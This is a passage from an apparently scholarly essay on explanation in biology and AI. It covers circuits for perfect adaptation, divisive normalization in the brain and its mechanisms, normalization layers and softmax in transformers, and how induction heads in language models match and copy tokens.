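A circuit's function cannot be reliably inferred from its structure. Only 229 of the 2,916 wirings with an incoherent feed-forward loop adapted robustly, so finding the loop in a cell is weak evidence that the cell uses it to adapt. The theorem also does not explain why a cell needs to adapt or why *E. coli* uses feedback for chemotaxis, which requires an evolutionary explanation. Ma and colleagues mention simulations by François and Siggia in which random gene networks evolved under selection for both sensitivity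 and precision. The resulting circuits also seem to fall into the two families, which suggests that selection can find such circuits without trying every wiring.

### What kind of explanation is a design principle?

*Revisiting generality in the life sciences* (Green, 2015) describes design principles as general dependencies between structures and functions under formally defined constraints, and calls their generality "constraint-based". The adaptation theorem has this kind of generality because it limits which networks can adapt perfectly, including networks that nobody has observed. The claim that feed-forward loops are common in bacteria and yeast, by contrast, generalizes from observed networks.

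Green and Jones (2016), in *Constraint-Based Reasoning for Search and Explanation*, distinguish two uses of such constraints. Researchers can use them to rule out candidate mechanisms that could not work, or to explain why systems made of different parts share the same organization. Green and Jones regard the second use as a separate kind of explanation that complements the mechanistic kind.

Matthiessen, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Systems Biology*, sees no need for a separate kind of explanation. Mechanisms can be step-by-step processes that end in a product, but they can also maintain a steady state by counteracting disturbances, as the methyl groups do in chemotaxis. On this view, the network model is a mechanism schema that experiments test and fill in, and constraints help researchers choose among candidate schemas.

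Levy and Bechtel reach a similar conclusion about network motifs. According to *Systems biology and mechanistic explanation* (Brigandt, Green and O'Malley, 2017), they argue that leaving out the molecules draws attention to the mechanism's organization, which is what produces the behaviour. Brigandt and colleagues think this may be largely right for a single motif, but they add that some systems biologists aim instead to classify every form of organization that could perform a function.

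In *Design Principles as Minimal Models*, Fang argues that integral feedback is a minimal model of systems as different as a bacterium and a thermostat-controlled heater. A minimal model is a drastic simplification that shares a few essential features with many real systems. In one example from physics, imaginary particles that can move in only six directions reproduce the flow of a real fluid through a pipe. Because the bacterium and the heater behave the same way through different mechanisms, Fang concludes that the explanation is not causal, and rejects both the mechanistic reading and the idea of a separate "design explanation".

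Fang argues that integral feedback is necessary for adaptation because its presence guarantees adaptation, but this shows only that it is sufficient. Fang needs the converse, that all adapting systems have integral feedback, which the necessity results provide.

None of these philosophers denies that chemotaxis has a molecular mechanism, or that the equation for integral feedback leaves most of it out. They disagree about whether the equation still describes causes, and about whether a limit on possible structures explains anything or only guides research. Matthiessen has the better case on causes, as do Levy and Bechtel. The Barkai-Leibler model predicts that if someone held the number of methyl groups fixed, the tumbling rate would no longer return to its old level, so the feedback is a cause of adaptation in that bacterium by the test of intervention.

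Green and Jones are more convincing about limits. A complete account of the methyl groups would explain how *E. coli* adapts, but not why unrelated circuits that adapt fall into the same two classes. The explanation for the shared classes comes from the algebra, so no experiment on a bacterium could change it.

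## Divisive normalization: one computation, many mechanisms

Divisive normalization has no characteristic wiring, whereas every circuit that robustly achieves perfect adaptation falls into one of two classes of wiring. Brains appear to perform normalization with different cells, connections and chemistry. These cases share an equation, but it is open to dispute whether that makes them cases of the same thing.

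### Canonical circuits and canonical computations

The cerebral cortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, has a similar layered structure in areas with very different functions. In the early 1990s Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin, working on the cat's visual cortex, described a small circuit, known as the canonical microcircuit, that the cortex might repeat from area to area. Its neurons excite and inhibit their neighbours, so a neuron's response depends on local connections as well as on the incoming signal.

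In the classical version, signals enter at layer 4, pass to layer 3 and leave through layer 5. In *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2025) review newer maps that add shortcuts, such as strong direct connections from layer 4 to layer 5. They still conclude that a few blueprints, each listing which cell types connect, describe cortical wiring efficiently, although areas and species differ in detail.

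Louie and Glimcher (2019) write in *Normalization Principles in Computational Neuroscience* that this repeated anatomy encouraged neuroscientists to look for repeated operations too, called canonical computations. They place these operations at the middle of David Marr's three levels of analysis: the goal of a system, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. Besides normalization, the candidates include adding up inputs with different weights and responding only above a threshold.

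Neither claim implies the other. One circuit can perform different operations if its settings differ, as the feed-forward loop does with AND and OR gates. Normalization also doesn't require a cerebral cortex, since some of the best evidence for it comes from the sense of smell in fruit flies, which have no cortex.

### The equation

The standard form of the normalization equation is

Rᵢ = γ Dᵢⁿ / (σⁿ + Σⱼ Dⱼⁿ).

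Rᵢ is the response of unit *i*, usually the number of electrical spikes a neuron fires per second. Dᵢ is its drive, the input that excites it. The sum runs over a group of units called the normalization pool, which normally includes unit *i*. The constant γ sets the maximum response, and the exponent n sets how steeply the response rises. The constant σ is the drive at which a unit reaches half its maximum when no other unit is active.

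With n = 2 and σ = 10, a unit with a drive of 20 responds at 400γ/(100 + 400) = 0.80γ. If a second unit also has a drive of 20, the first responds at 400γ/(100 + 400 + 400) ≈ 0.44γ, although its own input has not changed.

| Drive | Response alone | Response with a second unit at 20 | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20γ | 0.05γ | 24% |
| 10 | 0.50γ | 0.17γ | 33% |
| 20 | 0.80γ | 0.44γ | 56% |
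| 40 | 0.94γ | 0.76γ | 81% |
| 80 | 0.98γ | 0.93γ | 94% |

The response levels off because the unit's own drive appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Other units suppress the response because their drives appear only in the denominator. This suppression is proportionally strongest when the unit's own drive is weak. The second unit raises the drive needed for half the maximum response from 10 to about 22, which shifts the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape or maximum.

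The equation also predicts that a stimulus that excites a neuron weakly and its neighbours strongly can excite the neuron when presented alone but reduce its response to another stimulus. Take n = 1 and σ = 10. Stimulus A has a strength of 40 and drives the neuron fully, while stimulus B has a strength of 20 and drives it at a fifth of that, or 4. Both contribute their full strength to the pool. The neuron's response is 40γ/50 = 0.80γ to A alone, 4γ/30 = 0.13γ to B alone, and 44γ/70 = 0.63γ to both together.

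### Evidence from the primary visual cortex

Neurons in the primary visual cortex, or V1, respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle in a particular part of the visual field. Their responses level off as contrast increases, but the leading models of the early 1990s predicted that they would keep rising, because those models treated the neurons mainly as computing a weighted sum of light and dark. Researchers were already describing the leveling off with a curve first used for the retina in 1966, which has the same form as the standard curve for the speed of an enzyme reaction. As Louie and Glimcher explain, David Heeger's main advance in 1992 was to include the activity of a pool of other neurons in the curve's denominator.

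A V1 neuron's response levels off at the same contrast even when the stripes are at an angle that makes it fire more slowly. A limit on how fast the neuron can fire would not explain this, but normalization predicts it, since the pool's activity grows with contrast whatever the angle. Adding a second set of stripes at right angles to the first reduces the response, even when the second set has no effect by itself. Some V1 neurons also behave as in the example of stimuli A and B.

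Most of this work used cats and macaques, but *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex* (Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean, 2023) reported these effects in awake mice too. The strength of the effects varied from neuron to neuron by a similar amount.

Most of these experiments used stripes. In *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021) asked whether normalization also helps predict responses to natural images. They used recordings from 166 V1 neurons in two awake monkeys that saw images in rapid succession, each for 60 milliseconds. Their model passed each image through 32 filters, divided each filter's output by a weighted sum of all the outputs, and combined the results to predict each neuron's spikes. They fitted the filters and the weights used in the division to the recordings. They then compared the model with three others by the share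 of variance each explained, excluding random variation between repeats of the same image.

| Model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Filters without division | 46.6% |
| Division by a pool with equal weights | 48.9% |
| Division by a pool with learned weights | 49.6% |
| Three-layer artificial neural network | 52.3% |

Division improves on the simplest model by three percentage points, which closes about half of the gap to the best model. It makes a larger difference to how the model responds to crossed stripes, which clearly suppressed about half of the neurons in the model with learned weights and almost none in the model without division. The textbook version of division weights all angles equally, but in the learned version, filters with similar preferred angles contributed about 1.5 times as much as filters with dissimilar ones.

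The best model, the three-layer network, has no division step, but it also learned to suppress responses to crossed stripes, though in fewer neurons. Burg and colleagues think its deeper layers probably approximate normalization. The network's higher score also means that V1 neurons do something the normalization model leaves out.

### Evidence from the fly's sense of smell

In V1 it is hard to change the pool's activity without also changing the neuron's own drive. This is much easier in the fruit fly's olfactory system. Each smell receptor neuron has one main type of receptor, and all the neurons with the same type connect to the same small cluster in the brain, where they excite projection neurons that carry the signal onward. In *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes*, Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010) looked for "private" odours that activate only one type of receptor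 neuron, and a "public" odour that activates many other types but not that one. By mixing the two, they could vary a projection neuron's direct input separately from the activity of the rest of the system.

For one cluster they tested 20 mixtures. The public odour reduced the projection neurons' responses to the private one, and more of it reduced them further. They then asked how. Inhibition could raise the amount of input a neuron needs, as in the normalization equation, or it could lower the neuron's ceiling. A lower ceiling would remove the same percentage of every response. The public odour instead removed a larger percentage of weak responses than of strong ones, as in the last column of the first table. The equation that fitted best was

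R = γ r^1.5 / (r^1.5 + σ^1.5 + s^1.5),

where r is the firing rate of the receptor neurons that feed the projection neuron and s is the suppression from the rest of the system. It also fitted better than two models in which inhibition subtracts. The value of s rose in proportion to the total activity of the receptor neurons, which the team measured as a voltage in the antenna.

They then fixed these relations and used them to predict responses to odours they had not used to build the model. The predictions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in one cluster and about 87 percent in another. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the model was not fitted to the new data.

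### Evidence from value coding

Some neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the monkey cortex involved in eye movements, fire more when the monkey can earn more juice by looking at a particular target. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, found that these neurons fire less for the same reward when the other targets are worth more. Divisive normalization describes this change well. The drive is the value of the target, and the pool includes the values of the other targets.

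The fit does not hold in every task. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports recordings from another area while monkeys chose between lotteries.

The study found that normalization described the neurons well when the monkeys could choose freely, but poorly when only one of the two options could yield a reward. How well normalization fits therefore depends on the task as well as the brain area.

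### How neurons divide

Neurons have several ways to produce a response that looks like the result of a division.

The fly uses presynaptic inhibition, which weakens a signal before it crosses from one neuron to the next. Active receptor neurons excite local neurons that release GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. According to *Slow presynaptic mechanisms that mediate adaptation in the olfactory pathway of Drosophila*, GABA acts on the endings of the receptor neurons and reduces the calcium signal that controls how much transmitter they release. When Olsen and colleagues blocked the GABA receptors, the public odour no longer suppressed the response. The researchers attribute saturation to other causes, mainly synapses that weaken with use and the short pause a neuron needs after each spike. The equation combines saturation and suppression, but in the fly they have separate mechanisms.

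Shunting inhibition works by opening channels in a neuron's membrane, so that current leaks out. By Ohm's law, an input current I produces a voltage V = I/g, where g is the conductance, or leakiness, of the membrane. If the pool's activity P opens channels so that g = g₀ + kP, then

V = I/(g₀ + kP),

which has the form of the normalization equation with n = 1. Spikes complicate this, because they briefly raise the conductance themselves, and the effect on the firing rate is divisive only if the extra conductance fluctuates over time. The mechanism also makes a testable prediction. A leakier membrane reacts faster, so suppressed responses should be briefer as well as weaker. They are in the retina. In V1 the evidence is mixed, since conductance rises with contrast but also depends on the angle of the stripes, which a signal pooled over all angles should not.

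When one main class of GABA receptor in V1 is blocked, responses still saturate with contrast and crossed stripes still suppress them, which is evidence against shunting through those receptors as the cause. In *Divisive Inhibition Prevails During Simultaneous Optogenetic Activation of All Interneuron Subtypes*, Ingram, King and Crowder (2019) used light to activate all the inhibitory cell types in mouse V1 at once, which reduced the excitatory neurons' responses divisively. Inhibition in V1 can therefore act divisively, but the experiment does not establish that normalization usually works this way.

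Synaptic depression can also produce division without inhibition. A synapse that has just released transmitter has less left for the next spike. If each spike uses up a fraction u of the available transmitter and the supply recovers over a time τ, then at r spikes per second the share available settles at about 1/(1 + uτr). When two stimuli use the same synapses, each leaves less transmitter for the other. This could explain suppression by crossed stripes but not suppression by patterns outside the region a neuron responds to, because signals from those patterns arrive through different connections.

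Recurrent networks, in which neurons excite and inhibit one another in loops, could normalize by amplifying strong inputs less than weak ones. In balanced amplification, strong excitation and strong inhibition nearly cancel, so a small, brief excess of excitation produces a large response before inhibition catches up. A circuit that multiplies a weak input by five but a strong one by only two and a half would appear to suppress the strong input, even though it amplifies both.

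V1 may use more than one of these mechanisms. Suppression by crossed stripes begins almost at once and depends little on their angle, which suggests that it acts on signals arriving from earlier stages. Suppression from the surrounding area starts later and depends on angle, which suggests feedback within the cortex. *Feedforward Inhibition Allows Input Summation to Vary in Recurrent Cortical Networks* reports that responses in mouse V1 added up linearly when experimenters used light to drive neurons there directly, bypassing the eye. Some of the normalization seen with images may therefore arise before V1 or through feedback, although the level of activity and the local connections could also explain the difference. Much of the eye's adjustment to background light fits the same equation, but it takes place inside single receptor cells rather than in a network.

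### Is normalization a functional kind?

A functional kind is a category whose members do the same thing, whatever they are made of. Clocks are a functional kind because they all tell time, though some use pendulums and others quartz crystals. A useful kind also lets people apply what they learn from some members to the rest. Objects that weigh three kilograms are not a useful kind, because studying one reveals little about the others.

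Normalization supports inferences of this sort. A second odour in the fly, background light in the eye and crossed stripes in V1 all shift the response curve to the right on a logarithmic axis. Someone who knew only the fly results could have predicted the other two. The equation has also led to new predictions. Some experiments had found that attention shifts a visual neuron's response curve sideways, and others that it scales the curve upwards. In an extended model, attention multiplies the drive before the division, and which effect occurs depends on the size of the stimulus and how widely attention spreads. A later experiment on human vision varied both and confirmed the prediction. Louie and Glimcher conclude that brains share the algorithm but that the biological machinery varies.

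The opposing view is that normalization is only a flexible curve that many systems happen to fit. The exponent is 1 for light adaptation, 1.5 in the fly and about 2 on average in V1. The pool in the fly reflects total activity, whereas the pool that Burg and colleagues found in V1 is weighted towards similar angles. The order of operations also differs, since the standard equation raises each drive to a power and then adds, while the fly equation adds first. For two neighbours at 10 and an exponent of 1.5, the first method gives 63 and the second 89. The most general version has three exponents, a baseline and a separate weight for every input, so it can fit many different responses. Saturation alone is too common to define a kind of computation, since enzymes saturate too.

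A good fit cannot settle the matter, because rival rules often fit the same data. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, showed how to separate two of them. In the simplest divisive rule, people divide each reward by the sum of all the rewards on offer. In range normalization, they judge a reward by its position between the worst and the best:

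(R − Rmin)/(Rmax − Rmin).

Many earlier experiments could not distinguish these rules, so the new design varied the number of options. If the best option pays 50 points and its only alternative pays 14, the divisive rule values the best option at 50/64 = 0.78. Adding a third option worth 32 lowers this value to 50/96 = 0.52, while range normalization gives 1 in both cases. People first learned what the options paid and then chose between options from different sets. They chose options that had been the best of three at least as often as options that had been the best of two. Across eight experiments with a total of 500 people, the results went against the divisive rule. Range normalization did better, though it overestimated how often people would choose the middle options.

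This does not overturn the recordings from monkeys, which measured neurons' responses to visible targets, whereas Bavard and Palminteri inferred learned values from people's choices. But it shows that finding that a value depends on the alternatives is weak evidence of division. Stronger evidence would come from changing the pool while holding the direct drive constant, comparing division with specific competing models, and predicting new responses without refitting. The fly experiments did all three. The evidence is weaker in V1, where comparisons favour division over no division but a network without an explicit division step predicts responses better, and it is weaker still for value coding.

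Normalization is therefore best defined by function. A circuit normalizes if activity in an identifiable pool raises the input a unit needs to reach a given response, by an amount that can be predicted in advance. This is a stricter test than a good fit, but it allows circuits to differ in their exponents and pools. If the three-layer network passes it, the network normalizes even though nobody gave it a division step.

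Knowing that a circuit performs divisive normalization helps predict its responses but not its mechanism. A drug that blocks GABA receptors abolishes the suppression in the fly, but blocking one main class of these receptors in V1 leaves suppression by crossed stripes unchanged. Researchers have also linked problems with normalization to epilepsy, depression and schizophrenia. Even if all three involve the same faulty computation, they may need different treatments because its mechanism may differ between them.

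## Why divisive normalization recurs

Brains perform divisive normalization in several ways, so a shared mechanism cannot explain why the operation is so common. Neuroscientists usually explain its prevalence by what it achieves. The most developed proposal is that normalization lets neurons, whose firing rates are limited, carry more information about the world.

### Efficient coding

Natural images are redundant. A patch of sky next to a blue patch is usually blue too, so a neuron that responds to the second patch adds little information to one that responds to the first. In the 1950s and early 1960s, Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow proposed that the early stages of sensory processing remove this redundancy, an idea neuroscientists call efficient coding.

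Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control*, asked whether normalization could do this job. They passed photographs through pairs of filters that, like V1 neurons, each respond to edges at one angle in one place. Knowing one filter's response did not help predict whether the other's was positive or negative, but the sizes of the two responses rose and fell together. For example, both filters tend to respond strongly around the eyes in a portrait and weakly where the picture is smooth. Natural sounds showed the same pattern but white noise did not, so the pattern comes from the signals rather than the filters.

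If L₁ and L₂ are the two responses, the variance of L₂ for a given L₁ is roughly σ² + wL₁², where w measures how closely the filters are linked. Dividing by this variance removes the link:

R₂ = L₂² / (σ² + wL₁²).

Suppose σ and w are both 1. The typical size of L₂ is then 1 when L₁ is 0 and about 3.2 when L₁ is 3. After the division, R₂ averages 1 in both cases, so L₁ no longer indicates the size of the second response. With many neighbouring filters, the denominator becomes σ² + Σ wⱼLⱼ², as in the normalization equation with an exponent of 2 and a separate weight for each neighbour.

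Schwartz and Simoncelli chose the normalization weights that made the filters' responses to images and sounds as independent as possible. They fitted only the constant and the overall scale to each cell, not the weights, yet the model reproduced several effects that other researchers had recorded in V1 and the auditory nerve. For instance, stripes around a V1 neuron's receptive field suppress the neuron more when they are parallel to the stripes inside the field than when they are perpendicular. The model reproduces this because edges in natural images tend to continue in the same direction, which gives filters with the same preferred angle larger weights. With equal weights, it would predict no difference between parallel and perpendicular stripes.

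This is good evidence for an optimality explanation, because the measure of success comes from images rather than from the neurons. However, the comparison is mostly qualitative and uses typical cells. Later studies also found that division only partly removes the dependence, and can increase it when there are few inputs.

### The inputs that make normalization efficient

Bucher and Brandenburger (2022), in *Divisive normalization is an efficient code for multivariate Pareto-distributed environments*, started from the normalization equation and worked out which inputs it suits. They call a code efficient if its output carries as much information as possible about the input. When noise is low and firing costs nothing, this means that every combination of firing rates the equation can produce must occur equally often. They proved that this happens if and only if the inputs follow a particular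 multivariate Pareto distribution. For the standard equation with equal weights and N inputs, the condition is

P(D₁ > d₁, …, D_N > d_N) = 1 / (1 + Σ (dⱼ/σ)ⁿ).

The left side is the probability that every input exceeds its stated level. The exponent n and the constant σ must have the same values as in the normalization equation. Inputs that are usually larger than others need smaller weights in the pool.

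When the condition holds, the neuron uses every part of its response range equally often. With n = 2 and σ = 10, for example, a drive of 10 produces half the maximum response, and according to the formula half of all drives are weaker than 10. A drive of 20 produces 80 percent of the maximum, and 80 percent of drives are weaker than 20. If drives never exceeded 10, the upper half of the range would go unused, and a different response curve would carry more information.

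The distribution resembles natural signals in two ways. Very strong inputs are fairly common, with about 1 percent of drives above 100 in this example. Strong inputs also tend to coincide. Each input has a 1/5 chance of exceeding 20, so two independent inputs would both exceed it 4 percent of the time, but the formula gives 1/9, or about 11 percent.

Bucher and Brandenburger compared the distribution with the responses of two filters to 100 photographs, and it fitted better than a common alternative with the same number of parameters. They consider the average exponent of 1.2 comparable to estimates from neural data, although it is well below the average of about 2 for V1. They do not regard the analysis as definitive.

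Other codes can be just as efficient for Pareto inputs, so the theorem does not show that these inputs lead to normalization, and it is not a task-demand explanation. It also does not explain normalization where the inputs have a different distribution, unless firing carries a penalty. If each spike uses energy, an efficient neuron should fire at high rates less often, and the required distribution of inputs changes. Bucher and Brandenburger see the freedom to include any penalty as an advantage, but it also means that some penalty would make normalization efficient for almost any distribution of inputs. A convincing test therefore has to measure the penalty separately, as Dekel and Alon did for the lactose proteins of *E. coli*.

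The brain also seems to normalize signals at several stages in a row. An efficient first stage spreads its outputs evenly, so they no longer have the Pareto distribution that would make normalization efficient at a second stage. Bucher and Brandenburger leave this problem open. They add that maximizing information is a less relevant goal when neurons represent the value of options, because the animal needs to choose well.

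### Does efficient coding belong to mechanistic explanation?

*The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) argues that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly correspond to elements of the mechanism, and that otherwise it only redescribes the phenomenon. *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* (Kaplan, 2011) applies the same standard to models of neural computation. By this standard, the normalization equation explains little until someone connects its terms to synapses and cells.

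The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that describing circuits cannot explain why so many systems normalize, because normalization has no common circuit. Wajnerman Paz (2017) sets out and criticizes this argument in *Pluralistic Mechanism*. Chirimuuta proposes that these systems share a need to process information well, and that normalization meets that need. On this view, efficient coding models explain why normalization recurs while leaving out the biology. They also pass a test that mechanists accept, because they imply what would happen if things were different. For example, if visual input had different statistics, the best settings for normalization would change, and there is evidence that the visual system adjusts its settings to recent input.

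Wajnerman Paz replies that there is no common need either. Normalization appears to serve at least six purposes:

- keeping neurons sensitive across a wide range of inputs, as in the eye's adjustment to light
- making responses to a smell independent of its concentration
- helping to decode information spread over many neurons
- making different stimuli easier to tell apart
- averaging similar inputs, or selecting the strongest when they differ
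- reducing redundancy.

Wajnerman Paz concludes that efficient coding explains the spread of normalization no better than mechanisms do. Normalization in a single brain area can be explained in both ways, and the efficient coding explanation is itself partly mechanistic because it has to establish that the neurons normalize. A companion paper, *A mechanistic perspective on canonical neural computation*, argues that models of canonical computations are explanatory only when read as abstract descriptions of mechanisms.

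The argument from different needs is only partly convincing. The list rules out one shared need as the explanation, but normalization could still be common because it is useful for many jobs, as knives are in kitchens. The point about the mechanistic part is correct but modest, since showing that V1 normalizes does not explain why it does.

Chirimuuta is right that "why" and "how" are different questions. A complete account of GABA in the fly would not explain why mutual suppression among the fly's neurons is useful. Kaplan's reply, *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation*, argues that mechanistic explanation can accommodate a variety of mechanisms. That is true of each system taken separately, but it does not explain why the systems are alike. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, suggests describing computations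 through general components, such as logic gates, that different physical systems can share. This lets mechanists describe what the systems have in common, but it also does not explain why they have it.

Chirimuuta's argument is weak on how neurons reach the efficient state. It assumes that some process tends to optimize neural codes but does not specify one, and Wajnerman Paz agrees that this assumption contributes little to the explanation. But the assumption seems essential. If the images changed, the optimal settings would change too, but the neurons would keep their old settings unless some process adjusted them. So although efficient coding is a different kind of explanation from a description of the circuit, it still depends on a causal claim about evolution, development or adaptation.

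### The same form in artificial networks

Transformers contain two operations that resemble divisive normalization. One is layer normalization, the rescaling step that most analyses of transformers set aside. It takes the vector x for one token, with C components, and computes

yᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ − μ)/√(v + ε) + hᵢ,

where μ and v are the mean and variance of the components, ε is a very small constant, and the network learns gᵢ and hᵢ. Leaving out the learned terms and squaring both sides gives

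yᵢ² = C(xᵢ − μ)² / (Cε + Σ(xⱼ − μ)²).

This is the normalization equation with an exponent of 2. RMSNorm, a simpler version that many recent language models use, does not subtract the mean.

The other operation is the softmax, which turns the match s(i,j) between a query and each key into a share of attention:

A(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i,k)).

| Term | Brain | Layer normalization | Softmax in attention |
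|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | excitatory input to a neuron | a component's distance from the mean | exponential of the match |
| Exponent | usually 1 to 2 | 2, for the squared output | 1 |
| Constant | sets the neuron's sensitivity | tiny, prevents division by zero | none |
| Pool | a group of neurons | all components of one token's vector | the current and earlier positions |
| Effect of doubling every drive | responses rise, then level off | almost none | none |

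The largest difference between normalization in V1 and in transformers comes from the constant σ. In V1, σ is large enough to matter when the input is weak, so responses still increase with contrast. Layer normalization discards the overall strength of its input almost completely. In the softmax, the attention weights always add up to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no key matches well. Both operations still meet the functional definition of normalization, because a component or position needs more input to reach a given output when the pool is more active.

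Engineers built both operations into the networks; training did not discover them. They adopted normalization layers after 2015, when the earlier batch normalization made image-recognition networks train much faster and reach better results. They used the softmax to produce the weights that attention needs for a weighted average. Neither choice was meant to match the statistics of natural inputs. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) observes that new architectures often replace attention but almost always keep the normalization layers. Layer normalization therefore recurs across language models largely because designers copy what works, and its resemblance to the operation in V1 is not evidence of a shared cause.

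### Do networks need normalization layers?

Zhu and colleagues tested whether transformers can do without normalization layers. They first plotted the outputs of layer normalization against its inputs in trained networks for images and speech. For any single token the relation is linear, but the slope differs between tokens. In the deeper layers, the lines together form an S-shaped curve. About 99 percent of the points lie on its nearly straight middle, and the curve squashes the few extreme values.

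They then replaced each normalization layer with

yᵢ = gᵢ tanh(axᵢ) + hᵢ,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1, and the network learns a. This function treats each component separately, so it has no pool. They trained both versions from scratch, including LLaMA language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, on 200 billion tokens of text.

| Network and measure | With normalization | With tanh |
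|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ViT-B), accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, training loss | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| LLaMA 70B, training loss | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| LLaMA 70B, average score on 15 tasks | 0.549 | 0.549 |

The language models needed some adjustment, including an extra learned scale at the input. The largest image generator did slightly worse with tanh, but overall the two versions performed about equally well.

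Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for a better function and found erf(ax + s), another S-shaped curve. It raised the image classifier's accuracy to 82.8 percent, and accuracy on a DNA task from 86.9 percent with layer normalization to 87.3. They also tested which properties matter. A network with a plain linear function failed to train, but it reached 82.2 percent when they cut off the function's output at −1 and 1. Functions that were flat around zero or that rose and then fell did worse. The new function had a higher training loss than layer normalization, so its advantage came from performing better on new data.

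*SCALAR* (2025), a study of interactions between features in small language models, takes the tanh result to suggest that squashing may be the main benefit of normalization layers. *Holonorm* (Yongueng and Tembine, 2025) argues that tanh is an unreliable replacement because applying it to each component distorts the vector's direction. Its alternative keeps the direction and limits the length by scaling all the components by a shared factor, which brings back a form of pooling. The distortion may matter for some purposes, but the LLaMA results show that it does not prevent large language models from training well.

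Tanh keeps the saturation seen in the fly but drops the suppression by other neurons. Networks without layer normalization perform the same tasks, so the experiments refute the explanation that the tasks require it. Transformers may still need some form of divisive normalization, because these networks kept the softmax and their remaining weights could have learned to approximate a normalization pool, as the three-layer model of V1 seems to have done. The networks were also trained from scratch, so the experiments do not show whether a network trained with layer normalization still depends on it.

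## How induction heads work and what they contribute

Unlike normalization layers, induction heads form during training, so they are a better test of whether explanations from biology apply to learned circuits. Any such explanation needs a precise account of what these heads do, but researchers have used the term "induction head" for at least three different things.

### A circuit in two steps

Suppose a model has read "red fox saw red" and has to predict the next token. "Fox" is a reasonable guess because it followed "red" the first time. A first-layer head can't find "fox" by matching on "red", because its key at "fox" contains no information about the previous token.

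Two heads in different layers can solve this problem together. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and writes the identity of that previous token into the residual stream. The later one, the induction head, compares the current token with the identities the earlier head wrote.

| Position | Token | Record of the previous token | Matches the current token, "red"? |
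|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none | no |
| 2 | fox | red | yes |
| 3 | saw | fox | no |
| 4 | red | saw | no |

The induction head attends to position 2 and raises the probability of the token there, "fox". The same rule works for any pair of tokens. When there was no match, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to the first token of the text and had little effect.

Models with one attention layer copy more crudely. Their heads learn triples such as "keep … in mind", in which an earlier "keep" makes "mind" more likely after "in". A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" will also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because its choice between "mind" and "bay" cannot depend on the preceding word. These triples also depend on which words went together in the training data, whereas an induction head can use a new pairing from the prompt.

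### The matching and copying matrices

Let t(i) be a vector with a 1 in the slot for the token at position *i* and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix W_E turns it into a residual-stream vector. At the end of the model, the matrix W_U turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A softmax then converts these scores into probabilities. For each head, W_QK combines the query and key weights, and W_OV combines the value and output weights.

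If P is the previous-token head's W_OV, this head adds P W_E t(j−1) to the stream at position *j*. The induction head's match between the current position *i* and position *j* then includes the term

s(i,j) = t(i)ᵀ M t(j−1), where M = W_Eᵀ W_QK P W_E.

The comparison matrix M has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The circuit needs large values on the diagonal, where each token is compared with itself. Elhage and colleagues write the term containing M as Id ⊗ A ⊗ W, where Id means that the query comes from the current position, A is the previous-token head's attention pattern, which shifts the key by one position, and W is M.

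The induction head then changes the logits by

Σ A(i,j) C t(j), where C = W_U W_OV W_E.

The sum runs over all positions *j* up to the current one. For copying, the diagonal of C must be positive, so that attending to a token raises that token's logit.

Suppose M gives a match score of 5 between identical tokens and 0 otherwise. In the four-token example, "fox" receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98 percent, of the attention. If C raises a token's own logit by 3, the logit of "fox" rises by about 2.9. This multiplies its odds by about 19, raising a probability of 1 percent to about 16 percent. In a text of 1,000 tokens with one match, the same position would receive only 13 percent of the attention. Raising the match score to 10 would increase this to 96 percent, so longer texts require higher scores for matches.

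The matrices in trained models are less tidy, although *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports a relatively simple structure in the weights of a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M and C have 2.5 billion entries each, so Elhage and colleagues summarized them by their eigenvalues. If Cv = λv and λ is positive, the combination of tokens v raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, the eigenvalues of both matrices were strongly positive for every induction head.

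This is good evidence of matching and copying, but not proof. For example, if there are only two tokens and C has the rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4), its eigenvalues are both positive (1 and 2), yet the first token lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues also ran a more direct test, giving the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, although word statistics from training were no help.

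A later correction to the diagram of connections between heads shows that two of the induction heads also rely on an earlier head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit is therefore the minimal version, and some induction heads can match on more than one preceding token.

### Three definitions of an induction head

The loosest definition concerns only attention. Researchers give the model *s* random tokens, repeat them, and compute

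score = (1/(s−1)) Σ A(s+i, i+1),

where *i* runs from 1 to s − 1. This is the average share of attention that each repeated token gives to the token that followed its first occurrence. It is 1 for a perfect head and close to 0 for most heads.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used a stricter definition, which requires that on repeated random tokens the head both attend in this way and raise the logit of the token it attends to. This definition does not specify how the head produces that behaviour. The strictest definition also requires the mechanism, in which an earlier head supplies the record of the previous token.

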